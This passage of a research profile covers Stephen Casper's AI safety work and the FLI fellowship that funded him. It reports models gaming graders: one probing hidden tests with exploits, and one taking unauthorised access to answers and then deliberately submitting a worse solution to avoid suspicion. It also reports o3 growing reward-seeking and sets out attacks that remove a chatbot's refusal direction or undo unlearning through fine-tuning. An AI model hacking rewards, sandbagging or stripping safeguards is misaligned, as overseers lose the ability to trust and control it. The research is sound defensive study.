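Developers now also train models on tasks that a computer can check, for instance by running a model's code against tests. This is not RLHF, because no person judges the outputs. It should help with tasks that are too hard for people to judge, at least in mathematics and programming. It helps much less with disagreements about values, because no test can determine which of two political answers is fairer.

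Models can still hack rewards and try to mislead people even when a computer gives the reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) review several recent cases in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. METR, an independent evaluator, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. Anthropic reported that a model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

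Højmark and colleagues, one of whom had also worked on the 2023 survey, were interested in a related problem they call reward-seeking. A model might learn to do whatever it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. This is an example of a policy learning the wrong goal from correct rewards, and Casper and colleagues had described a case of it in 2023. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeker behaves like a well-aligned model as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Telling a model in a prompt what the grader rewards isn't a conclusive test either, because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested.

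The researchers therefore changed what models believed. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. In a coding task, both copies then had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the job. A model that follows its developers should break the promise more often when it believes the leadership wants the task finished, while a reward-seeker should break it more often when it believes the grader rewards finishing it.

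They tried this on two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version was much more sensitive to what it thought the grader wanted. The models also sided with the grader more as training went on in 14 other coding tests, where the documents were about harmless style choices such as which quotation marks to use. Højmark and colleagues had first tried the method on models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

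This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more reward-seeking, but the experiments covered only coding tasks and used unreleased versions of o3. Learning to cheat seems to strengthen the tendency. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

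Reward hacking and learning wrong goals from correct rewards, two problems that Casper and colleagues called fundamental to RLHF, have therefore persisted where automatic checks have replaced human judges. This weakens their distinction between the limits of RLHF and those of machine learning in general, but strengthens their case for not relying on a single method.

### Authorship and funding

The survey has 32 authors. Casper and Xander Davies, then at Harvard, were its main writers and organisers. Another 25 helped plan and write it, including two other Buterin fellows, Xin Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar. Hadfield-Menell was one of five advisers.

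The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists the survey as a result of the three fellows' work. In the acknowledgements of the September 2023 version, Casper and his colleagues thank six people for comments and credit the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment, but they do not name FLI. *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, which FLI also lists, does acknowledge its support. The fellowship may still have paid for some of Casper's time on the survey, and he did more of the work than most of his co-authors. The survey also fits FLI's definition of AI existential safety research because it outlines technical problems, although Casper and his colleagues wrote mainly about the language models of the time.

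## Robustness research, the move to Harvard and the programme's pause, 2024–2026

Adversarial training is weakest against unfamiliar attacks, but it can fail against familiar ones too. Ziegler and colleagues found in 2022 that text classifiers trained this way were still vulnerable to some attacks produced by the method used in training. In the later years of his fellowship, Casper worked on defences against unforeseen failures. He first tried altering a network's internal activations during training, and later helped test whether developers could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model altogether.

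### Attackers that see inside

In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022), Casper, Killian and colleagues took up the idea of Casper's undergraduate thesis, an attacker that can see its victim's internal state. They trained attackers against 20 fixed opponents in a simulated football game. Some attackers saw only the pitch. Others also saw the opponent's activations, or its estimate of how the game was going and the probability it gave to each move, or all of these. The attackers that saw activations played as well after 5 million time steps as those that saw only the pitch did after 50 million.

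The advantage was smaller against GPT-2-small, a language model. The attackers learned to alter the model's activations so that it wrote toxic text. Those that could see the activations learned faster, but the others caught up by the end of training.

The researchers also tried to use such attackers to make an agent more robust. In a simple simulation of a running animal, training against an attacker helped agents cope with changed conditions, but letting the attacker see inside the agent brought no clear further benefit. Results from one simple environment aren't conclusive, but at this point Casper could find flaws faster and had not yet found a better way to fix them.

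### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) alters a network's activations instead of its inputs. Other researchers had used it since at least 2018, mainly to protect image classifiers against small changes to their inputs. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), Casper, Schulze and colleagues tested whether it could also protect a network against failures that the developers had no examples of.

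To describe the method, they split the network at a chosen layer. The part before the split, f, turns an input xᵢ into activations, and the part after it, g, turns those activations into an output. LAT looks for the weights θ that solve:

min_θ Σᵢ max_δᵢ ℓ(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Here yᵢ is the correct output and the loss ℓ measures how wrong the network's answer is. As in ordinary adversarial training, an inner step finds the change δᵢ, no larger than ε, that most increases the loss, and an outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that change. The ordinary version uses f(xᵢ + δᵢ) instead of f(xᵢ) + δᵢ, so it can only reach activations that some altered input would produce.

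Suppose a smiley face triggers a trojan. A search through possible images is very unlikely to find the right arrangement of pixels. If the network represents a smiley with a few activations, a search through activations might produce those activations without finding the picture. But some altered activations match no possible input, so the network may learn to resist things that can't happen. Casper and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping the altered activations within the range of the unaltered ones in the same batch.

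They planted eight trojans in each of several models and then trained the models further on clean data, using LAT, ordinary adversarial training or random changes to the activations. Greater robustness often reduces accuracy on normal examples, so they ran each method with several values of ε and plotted its best trade-offs as a curve. The percentages below show how much more LAT improved the area under that curve than ordinary adversarial training did.

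| Model and task | Unseen attacks or unwanted text | Planted trojans |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, classifying images | LAT's gain 68% larger | 68% larger for patches, 1.5% larger for natural features |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, spotting descriptions of injuries | 1.1% larger | 1.0% larger |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, writing text (Anthropic data) | No clear difference | LAT better |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, writing text (BeaverTails data) | LAT better | Ordinary adversarial training better |

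The results for images are impressive except on natural-feature trojans, the most realistic kind, where LAT had almost no advantage. On the injury classifier, LAT and ordinary adversarial training nearly tied. This may be partly because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount, so the researchers' "ordinary" adversarial training for text altered the embeddings, the numbers that a model first converts words into, which is already close to LAT.

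Ordinary adversarial training made most versions of the image classifier more vulnerable to 18 kinds of unseen attack. With some settings, all three methods made Llama's trojans more entrenched. LAT was also harder to set up and less predictable, and the researchers had no principled way to choose ε.

The choice of layer also matters a good deal. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and kept one that gave both high accuracy and high robustness. A developer can't measure robustness to a failure nobody has thought of, so these results probably show LAT at its best. Still, they suggest altering a fairly early layer as a rule of thumb for language models.

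### How LAT has held up

The 2024 experiments did not cover jailbreaks or attackers who can edit a model's activations. Earlier research had found that whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests depends largely on a single direction in its activations. If an attacker removes that direction, the chatbot will comply with many requests it would have refused. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) tested this attack on Llama 2 7B.

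To find the direction, the researchers averaged the model's activations over 100 harmful requests and subtracted the average over 100 harmless ones. They scaled the result to length 1 and called it r. The attack replaces every activation vector x with x − r(r·x), which removes whatever part of x points along r. They then gave each model 520 harmful requests:

| Training | Requests refused after the attack |
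|---|---|
| Adversarial training on embeddings | 38% |
| Standard safety training | 20% |
| LAT | 17% |

The gap between LAT and standard safety training could be due to chance, because their confidence intervals overlap, but LAT clearly did worse than adversarial training on embeddings. In the LAT model, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with about 54% in the standard model, although Abbas and colleagues had expected LAT to spread refusal over many directions. An attacker could therefore find a better r in the LAT model, and that r also worked best against the other two models. However, the LAT model held up slightly better against directions taken from elsewhere.

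This doesn't contradict the results of Casper and colleagues, who had said they were not trying to stop people with access to a model's activations. But it is a serious weakness for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and change. The study tested one attack on one small model, and newer models may behave differently.

Open-weight models became Casper's main technical interest. He studied "model tampering attacks", which change a model's weights or activations rather than its prompt. In work he co-wrote in 2025, 16 or fewer steps of further training undid the effects of the best methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, according to a summary by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Tampering attacks also helped to predict how well a model would resist new prompt-based attacks, so they are useful for testing closed models too, if the tester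 has access to the weights.

### Deep Ignorance

If a model has learned something dangerous, later safety training tends to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to stop the model from learning it in the first place. EleutherAI, the nonprofit lab that worked on the study with the UK AI Security Institute, published a blog post with the same title. In it, the researchers write that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help in making one, even if it never refuses.

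They chose biology that could be relevant to weapons and filtered the training text in two stages:

1. A program looked for terms from a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. About 91% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight through.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those it judged to be about the dangerous topics.

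The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as the training. The researchers also tried a stricter filter that skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist had caught, between 8% and 10% of the total. They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (pieces of text).

To measure dangerous knowledge safely, they used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general abilities showed no clear decline.

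In the main test of whether the filtering had a lasting effect, the researchers trained the filtered models on the missing biology for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models still showed substantial resistance to learning it, whereas the best earlier defences had failed within a few hundred steps at most. One of those defences, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful text. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers trained the model on harmless Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models still lacked the biology knowledge.

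Casper ran the experiments on rival defences, including a combination of circuit breaking and LAT. The combination tended to resist some prompt-based attacks better than circuit breaking alone, but the two performed about equally well overall. LAT therefore added only modestly to a defence that others had developed, and helped less here than the 2024 results for images had suggested it would.

Filtering does not stop a model from using facts that someone puts in the prompt, and the filtered models did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, but this worked no better than filtering alone and often raised their test scores.

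Ten thousand steps is also not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection would need rarer expertise. This is plausible, but they had no measurements of how much data an attacker would need.

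The experiment also favoured the filter, because the researchers built the blocklist from the same collection of documents that they later used for the attack. This gave them an unusually good sample of what to remove. The models were weak for their size and had no training in following instructions.

Filtering seems to remove facts better than tendencies, which is a larger limitation. In other experiments, models trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to corrupt, perhaps because being rude takes no special knowledge. By the same reasoning, filtering biology papers would do nothing to prevent deceptive alignment, the failure that had worried Casper most in 2023. O'Brien has since begun to study how much training text discusses ways of testing and controlling AI, aiming to filter that out too. O'Brien also writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that Anthropic got similar results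 when it filtered its own training data.

*TamperBench*, a 2026 paper on FAR.AI's list of Casper's publications, compares defences more systematically than earlier work, covering 21 models and nine types of attack. The most damaging attack was usually "jailbreak-tuning", which combines jailbreaks with further training.

### From MIT to Harvard

*Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, the LAT paper and *Deep Ignorance* do not name the Future of Life Institute in their acknowledgements, and the institute does not list any of them as a result of its programme. The LAT paper credits the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, with providing some of the computing. *Deep Ignorance* credits a Cambridge fellowship with part of O'Brien's support and the company CoreWeave with donating processors.

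The fellowship may still have paid Casper's stipend while he worked on *Deep Ignorance*. His April 2025 biography from SCAI credits the fellowship and also lists him as a research resident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. He gave the institute as his affiliation on *Deep Ignorance* four months later.

By then he was also turning towards audits and governance. The 2022 football paper had already argued that auditors who can only query a system may miss flaws they would find with access to its internals. Casper told Shapira that around 2022 and 2023 he came to see poor governance as a bigger obstacle than a lack of technical tools, and that by 2026 governance took up about half his work. Several scandals in 2025 strengthened this view. ChatGPT flattered users to a dangerous degree, and the chatbot Grok praised Hitler and later helped people make fake nude pictures of others.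 Casper argued that these failures were foreseeable and that companies could have prevented them with methods known since 2023.

In the same interview he went further than many of his colleagues, supporting a pause in AI development and saying he would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He worries more about a few companies holding that much power than about those companies losing control of the systems. He still wants better safeguards for open-weight models, but said he might leave technical work if the field could make them about ten times more resistant to tampering.

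Casper had completed his PhD in computer science by the 2026 interview, in which Shapira said he had "just" received it. His thesis was about using model tampering attacks to test AI systems and make them safer, a subject that covers both LAT and much of his later work. If FLI's five years of funding began in autumn 2022, he finished before it was due to end in 2027.

He then became a tenure-track assistant professor of public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School. According to his Harvard biography, he is also affiliated with the university's engineering school and writes for the *International AI Safety Report*. His current projects with students at MATS include studying how to prevent AI incidents and checking AI laws for technical loopholes.

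### The pledge about later jobs

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now asks new fellows to make a promise about working for companies that are racing to build AI at least as capable as people and are not pushing for strong, binding regulation. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. A fellow who takes a job at such a company within two years of finishing the fellowship must give half of their gross pay, including bonuses and stock options, to a charity that they and FLI agree on.

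The pledge appears in FLI's terms for the round that closed in November 2025, but not in the 2021 notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI or FLI's 2022 announcement, so FLI probably introduced it between 2022 and 2025. It probably doesn't bind the first class, because its wording covers people who accept a fellowship after agreeing to it. It would not have restricted Casper in any case, since he went to a university. His Harvard biography states that he has never worked for big tech and never will.

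FLI wants its fellows to be free from financial conflicts of interest. A student who hopes for a job at OpenAI may be less willing to criticise the company, and the pledge makes the job less tempting. FLI also considers a move to one of these companies, even to a safety team, "a net negative for humanity". On that view, it would make little sense for a charity to fund five years of training for people who then join them. The pledge is milder than a ban and leaves fellows free to join universities, governments and nonprofits.

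The case against the pledge is that these companies have the most capable models, and some safety research depends on access to them. The experiments on reward-seeking, for instance, used unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3. If worried researchers stay away, the companies may hire less worried ones and build models that are no less powerful but less safe. The pledge also treats someone who tests a model for dangerous abilities the same as someone who makes it more capable. It may put off good applicants too, since half of gross pay can be well over half of take-home pay, depending on tax relief for donations.

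The argument about conflicts of interest seems stronger than the claim of net harm. Money can influence researchers whatever they work on, but whether a particular safety researcher does harm depends on what they do at the company and who would otherwise have the job. FLI's terms include no evidence on either point.

### The pause

The Future of Life Institute is not accepting fellowship applications in autumn 2026. It describes this as a pause to reflect on the programme and reassess its direction, and expresses pride in what the fellows have done.

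The programme had already become much smaller. FLI lists eight PhD fellows in the class of 2022, three in 2023, two each in 2024 and 2025, and none from the round that closed in November 2025. The annual stipend had not risen since 2021, so inflation had reduced its value. FLI does not link the pause to the size of the classes, the stipend or the pledge, and it has given no date for reopening.
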